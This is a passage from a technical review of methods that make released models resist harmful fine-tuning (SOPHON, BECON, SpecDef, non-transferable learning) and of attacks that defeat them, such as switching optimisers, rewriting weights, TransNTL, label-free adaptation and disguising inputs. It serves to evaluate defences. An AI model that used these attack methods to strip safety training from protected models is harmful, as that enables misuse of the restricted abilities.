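### Optimisers that rescale each weight

The slowdown in the valley comes from using one learning rate for both weights. With a learning rate of 1 for x and 1/1,000 for y, both weights reach the minimum in one step, even at a condition number of 1,000. Adam roughly corrects for this by dividing each weight's gradient by a running average of that gradient's recent size, so weights with gentle slopes move about as far as weights with steep ones.

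This works well when the valley runs parallel to one of the weights. If it runs diagonally, each weight's gradient mixes steep and gentle directions, and rescaling the weights separately helps much less. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the whole Hessian would correct for a valley in any direction, but a large network has far too many weights for that, so practical optimisers approximate the inverse.

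SOPHON's own tests hint that rescaling matters. Deng and colleagues found that Momentum and Nesterov, which use a single learning rate for all weights, barely improved the protected model. Adagrad, Adadelta and Adam, which rescale the update to each weight, recovered much of the restricted skill with longer training. This pattern fits a narrow valley, but it also fits a plateau, because Adam turns even tiny gradients into steps of ordinary size. It counts against the idea that the model sits in a local optimum that is hard to escape by any method.

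### The plateau account

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) argue in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* that a large condition number isn't enough. Their method, BECON, also tries to place the released model on a plateau of the harmful loss, where the gradient is so small that a training step barely lowers the loss.

They object that the usual convergence formula sets only an upper limit on the remaining error, and the error can fall faster than that limit. In the quadratic example, with curvatures of 1 and 1,000 and a start at x = 1 and y = 1, the loss is 500.5. One step with a learning rate of 1/1,000 removes all the error in y and reduces the loss to 0.5. Although the condition number is 1,000, that step removes 99.9% of the loss because the starting gradient is large. The error in x would still take thousands of steps to remove, but an attacker may not need to remove it.

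Nguyen and colleagues therefore derive a lower limit on the loss that remains. Write gap_t for the difference between the loss after t steps and the lowest possible loss. For ordinary learning rates and a condition number above 2, their result is

gap_{t+1} ≥ (1 − 1/κ)^{3(t+1)} · gap_0 − c · Σ_i (1 − 1/κ)^{3(t−i)} · ‖∇L(θ_i)‖²

where c is a positive number that grows with the learning rate. The first term shrinks slowly when κ is large. The second subtracts the squared gradients that the attacker meets along the way. To guarantee that a large gap remains, the defender needs a large condition number and small gradients together. (The sum in the paper starts at i = 1, but the steps of the proof give a sum from i = 0, which includes the gradient at the released weights.)

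The theorem assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least σ_min in every direction, so the gap can't exceed the squared gradient divided by 2σ_min. A model that is far from learning the harmful task can therefore have a tiny gradient only if σ_min is also tiny, which means the plateau isn't really independent of the curvature. The sum also runs over the attacker's whole path, whereas BECON flattens the loss only around the released weights.

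If a defender could multiply the harmful loss by 0.001 everywhere, every gradient would become a thousand times smaller, but an attacker using gradient descent could restore the original path exactly by raising the learning rate a thousandfold. Rosati and colleagues expect flat landscapes in general to fail as defences because they allow larger learning rates. To resist such an attacker, a plateau would have to end in steeper ground, so that large steps went wrong.

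To find a plateau, BECON takes one short step in the direction that lowers the harmful loss fastest and penalises the resulting fall. To increase the condition number, it splits each harmful batch into small groups, raises the largest squared gradient among the groups and lowers the smallest. These gradients stand in for σ_max and σ_min, which take too much compute to calculate for a language model. The terms partly conflict, since one flattens the harmful loss while another makes it steeper on part of the data. Nguyen and colleagues checked one small set of trained matrices in a model with 0.6 billion weights and found that σ_max rose and σ_min fell, as intended.

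They tested BECON mainly on language models that refuse harmful requests. In one setting, a company fine-tunes a model on 1,000 examples from a customer, a fifth of which are harmful. The harmful score is the percentage of answers to malicious questions that an automatic moderator flags. For Llama-2-7B, the scores after fine-tuning were:

| Training before the attack | Film reviews | News topics | Maths problems |
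|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 36.3 | 34.6 | 23.9 |
| Condition-number terms added | 12.5 | 13.6 | 20.1 |
| Plateau term added | 13.1 | 15.9 | 8.9 |
| Both added (BECON) | 11.2 | 13.6 | 3.7 |

The maths column supports the claim that the plateau matters most and that the combination works best. (Elsewhere the paper gives 10.4 for the plateau term alone.) The other two columns don't, because the condition-number terms did slightly better there than the plateau term, and the combination added little. On the newer Qwen3-4B, the condition-number terms alone beat the full method on maths problems, scoring 3.1 against 4.8 (lower is better).

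In the other main setting, an attacker has the weights of Llama-2-7B and fine-tunes them with LoRA on harmful data only. The harmful score was 1.0 after 5 epochs, 27.5 after 20 and 52.5 after 100. Increasing the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.00005 raised the score from 1.0 to 34.3. Most of these results come from a single run, but three runs at 20 epochs gave similar scores. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it, as their theorem would predict, since the guaranteed gap shrinks with more steps and larger learning rates.

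### Rewriting a network without changing what it does

Many different sets of weights compute the same function. For example, if a network multiplies its input by v and then by u, doubling u and halving v leaves every output unchanged. In many places in a real network, a defender or an attacker can similarly multiply one layer by an invertible matrix and the next by its inverse, provided that nothing between the layers stops the two from cancelling.

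Training changes even though the outputs stay the same. Suppose the two-weight network is trained to reproduce its input, with loss ½(uv − 1)². Both u = 1, v = 1 and u = 10, v = 0.1 are perfect solutions. The sharpest curvature at a solution is u² + v², which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. The largest learning rate at which gradient descent remains stable is therefore about 50 times smaller near the second solution.

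Rosati and colleagues built a defence, SpecDef, on this effect. They prove that large singular values in a weight matrix can force up the Hessian's largest singular value. SpecDef multiplies the top singular values of a few layers by a large number α and inserts extra layers that cancel the change, so the model behaves as before. But training is then stable only at learning rates so small that the updates are lost to rounding. With α = 10,000, fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight Llama model diverged at every learning rate they tried.

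Sophia, AdaHessian and Muon, three optimisers that correct for curvature or otherwise reshape the gradient, could not train models protected by SpecDef once α was high enough, although Rosati and colleagues found that such optimisers easily undid earlier defences. They attribute the failure to the approximations these optimisers make. However, SpecDef blocks authorised fine-tuning as thoroughly as unauthorised fine-tuning.

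An attacker can use the same freedom to undo the protection. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could merge SpecDef's extra layers back into their neighbours. They also prove a more general limit, which would hold even if a defender hid the extra layers. If the largest singular value in any of a network's n weight matrices is M, an attacker can reduce it to the k-th root of M by adding at most (k − 1)·n layers. For example, if M is a million, splitting each matrix into three reduces the largest singular value to 100.

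The resources this attack needs grow only in proportion to the size of the model. When SpecDef had altered one layer of the Llama model with α = 1,000,000, adding two layers let fine-tuning succeed again in about 100 steps. In a small model with every layer altered and α = 10 million, the attacker needed about ten times as many weights, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

The proof covers defences that work by increasing curvature. Rosati and colleagues show that, under fairly mild assumptions about the network and its data, only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit, so an attacker who rewrites those matrices can lower it again. They extend the conclusion to any method that delays harmful training. This extension is less secure because it relies on their earlier, unproven arguments from the literature that local optima and distance from good weights make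 poor defences.

SOPHON changes the function a model computes as well as how the weights express it, since the released model answers differently on restricted images. Expressing the same function with different weights can't restore a feature that the network no longer computes. But missing features could at worst leave an attacker no better off than starting from random weights. When fine-tuning a SOPHON model goes worse than training from scratch, the released weights must be an unusually bad starting point, which an attacker is free to change. Li and colleagues study one such change, which rescales a model's attention layers so that LoRA's updates act more strongly through some matrices and more weakly through others, while the model's outputs stay the same.

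### What the theories assume about the attacker

No definition in this literature sets a threshold for sufficient resistance. Zheng and colleagues require a condition number "much larger" than before but give no figure. Nguyen and colleagues, whose criteria for openly released models come partly from conditions that Rosati and colleagues proposed in 2024, measure resistance to harmful fine-tuning, general ability and the capacity to learn harmless tasks. They report resistance as a score after a chosen amount of training, so a model that passes at 5 epochs can fail at 20.

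The guarantees also apply only to narrow kinds of training. Zheng and colleagues assume that the attacker trains one linear layer by gradient descent. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the attacker uses the whole dataset at every step, with a single learning rate, on a strongly convex loss. Their experiments used small batches, LoRA and a variant of Adam, so the theorem motivates the results but does not predict them.

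Rosati and colleagues allow the attacker to choose the best learning rate and to rewrite the weights, but leave out anyone who can afford to train from scratch or to train a new model on the protected model's outputs. They think slowing convergence can still help where nobody is trying to defeat it, for example by making users less likely to remove a model's safety training by accident. They expect it to offer little protection against a skilled attacker with a large budget.

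## The tests SOPHON's designers ran

Deng and colleagues ran most of their tests on CAFormer, an image classifier with 54 million weights. They pretrained it on ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, as the original domain, and protected it against fine-tuning on five restricted datasets, one at a time. CIFAR-10, STL and CINIC (CIFAR-10 plus shrunken ImageNet pictures) contain pictures of objects, while MNIST and SVHN contain digits. The researchers also protected four other classifiers (three ResNets and a VGG) against fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, and a diffusion model against fine-tuning on photographs of faces.

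The designers' standard attack fine-tunes every weight for 20 epochs, or 5,000 steps, using the Momentum optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0001 and batches of 200 images. They run each experiment five times with different random seeds and report the average and standard deviation. They give a single value for the protected model's accuracy in the original domain, so they probably attacked one protected model five times. In that case, the standard deviations don't measure how much the results would vary if a developer built the defence again.

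Deng and colleagues split each restricted training set into two equal halves so that the defender and the attacker would have different pictures. Their count of 250 steps per epoch for CIFAR-10 doesn't fit this split, because half of its 50,000 training pictures would fill only 125 batches of 200. Perhaps the attacker had the whole set, or an epoch went through the attacker's half twice. Either way, both sides used pictures from the same collection, so these experiments don't test how well SOPHON would work against an attacker whose pictures come from somewhere else.

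### Results under the standard attack

After 20 epochs on CIFAR-10, the protected CAFormer reached 15.2% accuracy when the attacker fine-tuned all the weights. Re-initialising the last layer first gave 13.3%, and training only that new layer gave 10.4%. Guessing would give 10%. When the attacker tuned all the weights, the unprotected model reached about 85% and a non-transferable model 84 to 87%. A network trained from scratch reached 62.7%, so under this attack SOPHON's weights were a far worse starting point than random ones.

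The non-transferable model also reached a surprisingly high accuracy of 56.2% when the attacker trained only a new last layer, against 44.5% for the unprotected model. Training it to misclassify CIFAR-10 images had apparently given it better features for classifying them. SOPHON's model reached 10.4% on the same test, which means that the damage extends to earlier layers.

The other datasets and architectures gave similar results. The table shows accuracy in the restricted domain after 20 epochs, and the protected model's accuracy on ImageNette:

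| Model and restricted data | From scratch | Unprotected | SOPHON | SOPHON on ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAFormer, CIFAR-10 | 62.7 | 84.9 | 14.3 | 96.2 |
| CAFormer, CINIC | 51.3 | 74.4 | 8.8 | 97.6 |
| CAFormer, STL | 46.3 | 71.7 | 11.0 | 97.4 |
| CAFormer, MNIST | 98.4 | 99.0 | 11.8 | 97.6 |
| CAFormer, SVHN | 84.8 | 93.2 | 19.6 | 97.8 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 61.5 | 70.9 | 16.7 | 95.6 |
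| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 70.0 | 73.4 | 11.9 | 94.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 72.1 | 71.5 | 12.0 | 95.0 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 78.8 | 84.6 | 18.0 | 91.2 |

SVHN has the highest figure in the SOPHON column, but its 19.6% probably reflects no skill. Accuracy was 19.6% at every check from the first epoch to the last, in every run. A model that answered "1" to every picture would get the same score, because the digit 1 makes up 19.6% of SVHN's test pictures. On MNIST, accuracy stayed at 11.3% for fifteen epochs, which is about the share of 1s in that test set.

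VGG is therefore SOPHON's weakest real result. Its accuracy stayed near 11% for ten epochs, then rose to 17.4% by epoch 15 and 18.0% by epoch 20, still 60 percentage points below the accuracy reached by training from scratch.

In two rows of the results, pretraining gave almost no advantage for SOPHON to remove. Training ResNet-18 from scratch worked slightly better than fine-tuning the unprotected model, and on MNIST the two were within a point of each other. SOPHON clearly spoiled the weights for fine-tuning in both cases, but an attacker could have trained from random weights instead with almost no loss in performance.

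Protection lowered CAFormer's accuracy in the original domain by 3.4 points, from 99.6% to 96.2%. The test set has only 500 pictures, so CAFormer went from 2 mistakes to 19. The other architectures lost between 3.6 and 4.2 points. Deng and colleagues note that larger protected models generally score higher on ImageNette, and suggest that extra weights make it easier to satisfy both goals. There is little evidence for this, because the larger models also scored higher before protection and the losses differ by four pictures at most.

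### How strong the comparison with training from scratch is

The 62.7% for training from scratch seems to come from a learning rate of 0.01, a hundred times the rate in the standard attack. In Deng and colleagues' learning-rate tests, training from scratch reached 62.8% at 0.01 but only 54.9% at 0.0001. Using the better rate makes the test easier for SOPHON to pass, because a protected model passes if fine-tuning it does no better than training from scratch. It also means fine-tuning and training from scratch used different learning rates.

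Even 62.7% is low for CIFAR-10. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, trained a network of only two million weights from scratch and reached 94%. An ordinary version took 45 epochs and about 18 seconds on one A100 processor, and a heavily tuned version took ten epochs. Fulcrum reported in *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* that the time was down to 1.83 seconds by 2026. The comparison isn't exact, because Jordan used the full training set and varied the pictures by flipping and shifting them. But an attacker who wanted a CIFAR-10 classifier could train one from scratch and wouldn't need CAFormer, protected or not.

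The experiment still tests the mechanism, because CIFAR-10 stands in for a task that really is hard to learn from scratch. But 62.7% is the result for one large network after one short training run. The most SOPHON could achieve here depends on the attacker's best alternative, and is much less than the gap between 62.7% and 85% suggests.

### The image generator

For the generation tests, Deng and colleagues pretrained a diffusion model on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and tried to stop others fine-tuning it on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. They measured the mean squared error of the predicted noise, so lower is better for the attacker. Deng and colleagues report these losses on faces:

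| Model | At release | 1 epoch | 10 epochs | 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | – | 0.614 | 0.490 | 0.479 |
| Unprotected | 0.477 | 0.457 | 0.447 | 0.445 |
| SOPHON | 0.990 | 0.913 | 0.842 | 0.705 |

A network starting from random weights did better after one epoch than the protected model did after twenty. Protection raised the model's loss in the original domain from 0.478 to 0.500. Deng and colleagues also tried a second set of faces, FFHQ, and found that fine-tuning could not reduce the protected model's loss on it.

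On CelebA, though, the loss was still falling when the test ended, and about half of the fall came in the last ten epochs. Deng and colleagues don't report a longer run or a different optimiser for the generator. They also judged the generator by how well it cleaned up noisy photographs and did not measure the quality of new faces made from pure noise, even though generating such faces is the misuse they want to prevent.

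### A different optimiser

Deng and colleagues then attacked the protected CAFormer with five optimisers. For the three that made progress, they continued training for another 30 epochs. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies:

| Optimiser | From scratch, 20 epochs | Unprotected, 20 epochs | SOPHON, 10 epochs | SOPHON, 20 epochs | SOPHON, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 62.2 | 85.0 | 10.2 | 10.6 | – |
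| Nesterov | 62.6 | 84.9 | 10.1 | 10.4 | – |
| Adagrad | 64.2 | 84.6 | 9.9 | 22.2 | 49.8 |
| Adadelta | 64.4 | 87.3 | 17.6 | 56.4 | 78.8 |
| Adam | 63.5 | 89.9 | 10.0 | 50.2 | 75.6 |

The main result therefore depends heavily on using Momentum for the standard attack. With Adam, the most familiar alternative, the protected model classified half the images correctly after 20 epochs. After 50 epochs with either Adam or Adadelta, its accuracy was well above that of a model trained from scratch.

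Some attacks using Adagrad succeeded, although the average does not show it. The five runs averaged 49.8% after 50 epochs, with a standard deviation of 32.4 points. That average and spread are possible only if at least one run finished above 66%, which is also better than training from scratch.

Something similar happened with Momentum at a learning rate of 0.01. After 15 epochs, every run on the protected model was at 10.0%. Five epochs later the average was 39.2%, with a standard deviation of 34.8, so at least one run must have passed 63%, or 70% if the failed runs stayed near 10%. Deng and colleagues regard 0.01 as too high for fine-tuning, because the unprotected model also did badly at that rate, averaging 41.9%. But an attacker can train several times and keep the best result, as Henderson and colleagues assumed in their definition of blocking, so an average with such a large spread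 is weak evidence of safety.

The late jumps in accuracy at the higher learning rate fit the idea that the protected model sits on a plateau, since larger steps cross a flat region faster. Deng and colleagues did not measure the gradients, so this explanation is an inference from the accuracies.

### The reply about effort

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who keeps fine-tuning can beat training from scratch by what they report as 10.1 to 13.4 percentage points, though their own 20-epoch results give 12.1 points for Adam and 14.4 for Adadelta. They argue that this takes about ten times the effort (40 to 50 epochs rather than three or four) and that the result is still well below what the unprotected model achieves.

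Both parts of the reply are true, but these attacks still count as partial successes by the designers' own definition, because the results fall between training from scratch and fine-tuning the unprotected model. Adam recovered a little under half of the pretraining advantage and Adadelta a little over 60%. Those are large shares, given that SOPHON is meant to leave the attacker with none of that advantage.

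The figure of ten times the effort also compares the time taken to reach two different levels of accuracy. For an attacker who uses Adam and needs only 50%, the gap is more than tenfold, because the protected model takes about twenty epochs to get there and training from scratch passes 50% in one. But training the same network from scratch with Adam levelled off near 63%, so for an attacker who needs 75%, the extra epochs on these figures gave higher accuracy than starting over did.

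The attack doesn't take much computation in absolute terms either. Fifty epochs come to 12,500 steps, about a tenth of the 120,000 simulated fine-tuning steps the defender runs to build the protection. The simulated attackers use various batch sizes, so the step counts aren't exactly comparable, but the attack clearly takes less computation than the defence.

SOPHON met only some of its goals in these tests. The protected model stayed less accurate than the unprotected one and took longer to reach a given accuracy, but the attacker's final accuracy was still higher than training from scratch would give.

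### Fifty simulated steps and five thousand real ones

Deng and colleagues conclude that the protection generalises well to optimisers other than Adam, the only one their simulated attackers used. But their table shows that fine-tuning with Adam also overcame the protection, so the failure can't be explained by the optimiser being new to SOPHON.

The length of training is a better explanation. Each simulated attack lasted 50 steps, while the standard attack lasted 5,000. With Adam, accuracy stayed at about 10% for ten epochs, or 2,500 steps, which is impressive given that this is 50 times as long as the simulation. Accuracy then rose to 23.2% by epoch 15 and 50.2% by epoch 20. If Deng and colleagues had stopped at epoch 10, Adam would have looked as harmless as Momentum.

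The same doubt applies to results that still look good. The longest Momentum attack, with batches of 50, ended at 9.9% after 20,000 steps. Those runs used a learning rate of 0.0001, so they tested whether a weak method would work if given more steps. Deng and colleagues didn't try Adam on the other four architectures or the other restricted datasets, and all the figures in the first table above come from the Momentum attack.

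### Accuracies near 1%

In the tests of learning rate and batch size, the protected model sometimes did much worse than guessing. With a learning rate of 0.00001, it correctly classified 1.4% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures after one epoch and 0.9% after twenty. At the standard learning rate and batch size, it scored 1.0% after one epoch and 1.4% after five, then rose to between 8 and 10%.

A model so far below chance must still be detecting something about the pictures, but it need not be able to recognise all ten classes. A model that answered "truck" for every animal and "cat" for every vehicle would score 0%, although it could only tell animals from vehicles. Alternatively, the model might have kept most of the restricted skill and reversed its answers. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases. A simple check would be to freeze the model, fit a new last layer to its features and measure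 the accuracy. Deng and colleagues ran such a test in their main experiment and got 10.4%, but they don't report it for the models that scored 1%.

The most likely explanation is the inverse cross-entropy loss, which rewards the model for giving the correct class a low probability. Deng and colleagues published separate programs for this loss and for the one that pushes predictions towards uniform, but they don't state which loss produced which results. The learning-rate and batch-size tests may have used a model trained with the inverse loss, and the other tests may have used one trained with the uniform loss. But the recorded accuracy at release is 10.0% in all of these tests, and a model trained with the inverse loss should already have been far below that.

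Deng and colleagues report the standard attack on CAFormer and CIFAR-10 in six places, with final accuracies of 15.2, 14.3, 12.0, 10.6, 8.9 and 8.1%. After one epoch, the accuracy was 10 or 11% in four of them and 1.0% in the other two. Random seeds are unlikely to produce such a split when the five runs within each test agree so closely, so something else differed between the tests. The differences are small compared with the gap to training from scratch, but they make it harder to know exactly which defence each test measured.

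### The reviewers' concerns and the remark on LoRA

In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which accepted SOPHON, began publishing a short review with every accepted paper, giving the programme committee's reasons for accepting it and its remaining concerns. The organisers explained in *CFP Changes for the 2024 Conference* that reviewers had been asking for too many changes, and might accept more papers if their criticisms appeared in public. Authors could publish a reply or revise the paper to have a concern removed. A published concern is therefore a normal part of acceptance, but it does mean that the revisions had not resolved it.

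The committee called SOPHON a valuable step forward and listed two concerns. The first was that an attacker can always train from scratch, so any accuracy above what that achieves is a partial success for the attacker. Deng and colleagues set the same standard, and SOPHON fails to meet it in the long runs with Adam and Adadelta.

The second concern was that the tests cover only some of the ways to train or adapt a model, so it is unclear how well the results would apply to others. Deng and colleagues make a similar point in their discussion, where they describe SOPHON's effectiveness against newer techniques such as LoRA as unknown. They add that it remained effective in preliminary experiments with LoRA on CAFormer, but they give no accuracies, training lengths or settings, so this is weak evidence. They also leave open whether the method would work on language or audio models.

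Even ordinary fine-tuning can give very different results in another setting. When Hong and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of a SOPHON model in their own benchmark, its accuracy on the restricted domain rose from 24.8% to 72.9%.

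## An independent benchmark of SOPHON and four related methods

The 72.9% comes from NTLBench, a benchmark that Hong and colleagues published with their survey. It tests SOPHON and four non-transferable learning methods against the same 15 attacks. SOPHON was the easiest of the five to fine-tune for the restricted domain, which contradicts a basic finding of its designers' tests.

### The five methods and the test conditions

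The oldest of the other four methods is Wang and colleagues' original non-transferable learning (NTL). CUTI-domain trains the model to fail on restricted pictures and on hybrids that combine their content with the visual style of original pictures. CUPI-domain is a later method from the same group. H-NTL separates a picture's content from its style and trains the model to answer by content in the original domain and by style in the restricted one, where style is a poor guide to the right answer. Of the five methods, only SOPHON simulates fine-tuning while building the protection, and only its original paper included tests against fine-tuning on restricted data.

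NTLBench uses images from nine groups of datasets. The domains within a group contain the same classes but look different, as handwritten digits differ from photographed house numbers. One domain serves as the original and another as the restricted one, which gives 116 possible pairs. With five network families and 15 attacks, Hong and colleagues count more than 40,000 possible experiments.

The published attacks cover a small part of that space. They all use one network, VGG-13, and one group, CIFAR and STL. This VGG-13 has no batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the signals between layers and makes deep networks easier to train. Results for each group are averages over its pairings, so the CIFAR and STL figures seem to combine two experiments, one in each direction. These figures are given without standard deviations.

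In each attack, the attacker has 10% of a training set and trains for up to 50 epochs. The three kinds of attack differ in the data available:

- labelled pictures from the restricted domain (four attacks)
- pictures from the original domain only (five attacks)
- unlabelled pictures from the restricted domain (six attacks)

The benchmark is independent of SOPHON's designers, but Hong and Liu, who worked on it, also helped design H-NTL, one of the methods tested, and TransNTL, the strongest of the attacks that use original data.

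### The cost before any attack

Protection had already cost SOPHON a good deal of accuracy before anybody attacked it. These are the accuracies at release, in per cent:

| Training | Original domain, all nine groups | Restricted domain, all nine groups | Original domain, CIFAR and STL | Restricted domain, CIFAR and STL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.0 | 43.0 | 88.2 | 65.7 |
| Plain NTL | 76.3 | 14.8 | 83.9 | 9.9 |
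| CUTI-domain | 76.9 | 12.2 | 85.1 | 10.7 |
| H-NTL | 79.0 | 15.3 | 87.2 | 9.9 |
| SOPHON | 74.4 | 18.1 | 69.5 | 24.8 |
| CUPI-domain | 69.6 | 10.4 | 86.0 | 11.3 |

SOPHON lost an average of 8.6 points of accuracy in the original domain, compared with 3.4 points in the designers' main test. The loss ranged from 0.6 points on one group of photographs to 20.4 on Office-Home, a collection of everyday objects in four visual styles. CUPI-domain has a lower average accuracy in the original domain than SOPHON only because it scored 11.6% and 0.8% on two groups.

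Hong and colleagues score each method by averaging its accuracy in the original domain with its error rate in the restricted domain. Across the nine groups, CUTI-domain has the highest average score of the five methods, about 82, and SOPHON has the lowest, about 78. An ordinary model scores 70.

SOPHON had some of its worst results on the CIFAR and STL group, which was used in all the attacks. The protected model lost 18.7 points of accuracy in the original domain and still classified a quarter of the restricted images correctly, while models protected by the other four methods were close to guessing on those images.

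### Fine-tuning on labelled restricted pictures

The first kind of attack is the one SOPHON was built to resist. The attacker either trains the last layer alone or trains the whole network, and in each case either keeps the old last layer or replaces it with a new one. The restricted-domain accuracies afterwards were:

| Method | Before | Old last layer only | New last layer only | Whole network, old last layer | Whole network, new last layer |
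|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain NTL | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.6 | 17.6 | 37.8 |
| CUTI-domain | 10.7 | 10.6 | 9.7 | 8.8 | 15.9 |
| H-NTL | 9.9 | 10.0 | 9.7 | 53.3 | 10.4 |
| SOPHON | 24.8 | 24.5 | 16.8 | 72.9 | 68.5 |
| CUPI-domain | 11.3 | 11.0 | 12.1 | 58.4 | 53.1 |

Training only the last layer recovered no accuracy in the restricted domain for any of the five methods, so all of them had damaged the model's internal features as well as its output. Training the whole network brought the SOPHON-protected model to 72.9% accuracy in that domain. The model also kept 68.0% accuracy in the original domain, almost all of what it had before the attack.

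Plain NTL and CUTI-domain look much safer because their figures are low, but the attack also destroyed most of their accuracy in the original domain. When the attacker trained the whole model, that accuracy fell from 83.9% to 13.9% for plain NTL and from 85.1% to 10.1% for CUTI-domain. After up to 50 epochs on labelled pictures, these networks could hardly classify anything in either domain. An attacker who saw this happen would change the learning rate or start again from random weights.

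The results also vary a lot with small changes to the attacker's recipe. Replacing the last layer before training the network cut the attacker's accuracy from 53.3% to 10.4% against H-NTL but raised it from 17.6% to 37.8% against plain NTL. An attacker can try all four recipes and keep the best result, so 37.8% is the fairer figure for plain NTL, though it is still about half the attacker's accuracy against SOPHON.

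### Attacks that use only original data

Someone authorised to use a model in its original domain will often have pictures from that domain but none from the restricted one. Ordinary fine-tuning on original-domain pictures barely changed restricted-domain accuracy for plain NTL, CUTI-domain and CUPI-domain, and raised it to at most 16.2% for H-NTL. For SOPHON, it rose from 24.8% to 38.1%.

The effect on SOPHON's permitted skill was larger. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the original training set raised its accuracy in the original domain from 69.5% to 83.4%, within five points of an ordinary model. Such brief fine-tuning could hardly have done this if the skill had been lost. The repair steps in SOPHON's own training had evidently left much of the accuracy unrestored.

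TransNTL was far more effective. Hong, Shen and Liu introduced it in *Your Transferability Barrier is Fragile* in 2024, after noticing that a model trained by non-transferable learning (NTL) to fail in one domain also fails on unfamiliar pictures unrelated to that domain. In one experiment, the original domain was MNIST's plain digits and the restricted domain was the same digits on coloured backgrounds. When the researchers added moderate random noise to the plain digits, an ordinary network still classified 95.6% of them correctly, compared with 66.1% for a network trained with plain NTL and 9.1% for one trained with CUTI-domain.

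The models failed on noisy pictures in the same way as in the restricted domain. They put nearly every picture into a single class with great confidence, whereas an ordinary network becomes less confident as pictures become stranger. Hong, Shen and Liu attribute this to the shape of the loss. The protected weights lie in a very sharp minimum for the original domain, where small changes quickly worsen performance, but in a much flatter region for the restricted domain. The failure therefore carries over to new pictures more readily than the models' skill in the original domain does.

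This gives an attacker a substitute for the missing restricted data. Slightly distorted original pictures trigger the same failure, and the attacker knows the right answers because the model already classifies the clean versions correctly. TransNTL trains the model to give the same answer for a distorted picture as for the clean one, using various kinds of noise and blur. It also moves the weights towards regions where the loss on the original domain is flatter. Repairing the model around the original domain also undoes most of the damage in the restricted domain.

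Hong, Shen and Liu tested the attack with 10% of the original training data. The table gives accuracy in the restricted domain before and after:

| Original and restricted domains | Ordinary model | Plain NTL | CUTI-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, other digits | 47.5 | 12.2 → 37.6 | 8.7 → 48.4 |
| SVHN, other digits | 54.7 | 10.6 → 48.2 | 10.9 → 55.3 |
| CIFAR-10, STL | 68.5 | 10.1 → 49.7 | 9.9 → 62.3 |
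| STL, CIFAR-10 | 62.4 | 11.1 → 60.3 | 10.2 → 65.2 |
| VisDA computer graphics, photographs | 34.0 | 5.5 → 22.5 | 10.3 → 31.2 |

In three of the five cases, the attacked CUTI-domain model slightly outperformed an unprotected model. Six rival attacks, borrowed from work on removing watermarks and hidden triggers, mostly failed with the same data. Consistency training accounts for most of the attack's gain over ordinary fine-tuning. On the CIFAR-10 and STL pair, ordinary fine-tuning left plain NTL at 10.1% accuracy, adding the consistency term raised it to 44.8%, and adding the preference for flat regions of the loss raised it to 49.7%.

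NTLBench then extended the TransNTL attack to SOPHON, whose accuracy on the restricted domain rose to 60.1%. An ordinary model scores 65.7% there without fine-tuning, so the attack restored about 86% of the accuracy that protection had removed. After the same attack, CUTI-domain, CUPI-domain and H-NTL scored between 60.6% and 63.7%, and plain NTL scored 44.3%.

Hong, Shen and Liu also proposed a defence that repairs the damage before release. While building the barrier, the developer trains the model to treat disturbed original pictures like clean ones, which leaves the attacker nothing there to fix. With CIFAR-10 as the original domain and STL as the restricted one, the revised CUTI-domain model's accuracy stayed at 10.0% after the attack, while the old version's had risen to 62.3%. The defence worked less well on VisDA, where accuracy rose from 7.0% to 23.6%, compared with 31.2% for the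 old version after the same attack.

The defence uses the same collection of disturbances as the attack, so the 10.0% is weak evidence of how well it works against an attacker who chooses different ones. It also does nothing to stop an attacker who has labelled restricted pictures. The published tests don't include SOPHON.

### Attacks that use unlabelled pictures

Restricted pictures are often easy to collect but take work to label. The third kind of attack needs no labels because it uses techniques called source-free domain adaptation. Researchers developed these for harmless purposes, such as adjusting a medical classifier to a new hospital's scanner when the old patients' data are private. Most of the techniques have the model guess labels for the new pictures, then train it on the guesses that look reliable.

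Hong and colleagues ran six such methods. The most effective against SOPHON was SHOT, which keeps the last layer fixed and adjusts the features until the model gives a confident answer to each picture and uses all the classes overall. SHOT raised SOPHON's restricted accuracy from 24.8% to 56.7%. Two others, NRC and DIFO, reached 55.6% and 51.3%. (DIFO also consults a second large model trained on pictures and text, so some of the recovered skill may have come from there.)

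SOPHON may have been easy to attack with SHOT because it started at 24.8%. Guessed labels help only if enough of them are right, and a model at chance level gets few right. SHOT raised plain NTL only to 29.6% and did not improve CUPI-domain. But a low starting point did not guarantee safety. Another attack method, PLUE, raised CUTI-domain from 10.7% to 63.8% and plain NTL from 9.9% to 52.8%.

Across the three kinds of attack, the best result against each method was 52.8% for plain NTL, 60.6% for CUPI-domain, 63.7% for H-NTL, 63.8% for CUTI-domain and 72.9% for SOPHON. None of the five methods protected the restricted domain from an attacker who could choose among all 15 attacks.

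### Disguising the pictures instead of changing the model

An attacker may not need to change the weights. *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes JailNTL, which alters restricted pictures until the protected model treats them as permitted ones. One network learns to give restricted pictures the look of permitted ones while keeping what they show. A second network has to be able to turn each disguised picture back into the one it came from, which checks that the content survives. The protected model's scores guide the disguise, so the attack also works on a model behind an online service if the service returns those scores.

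With 1% of the original training data and unlabelled images from the restricted domain, JailNTL raised accuracy on STL from 9.0% to 64.7% for a CUTI-domain model and from 9.8% to 61.4% for a plain NTL model. It did less well when the two domains looked less alike, reaching 21.7% and 25.4% on VisDA. Xiang and colleagues did not test SOPHON.

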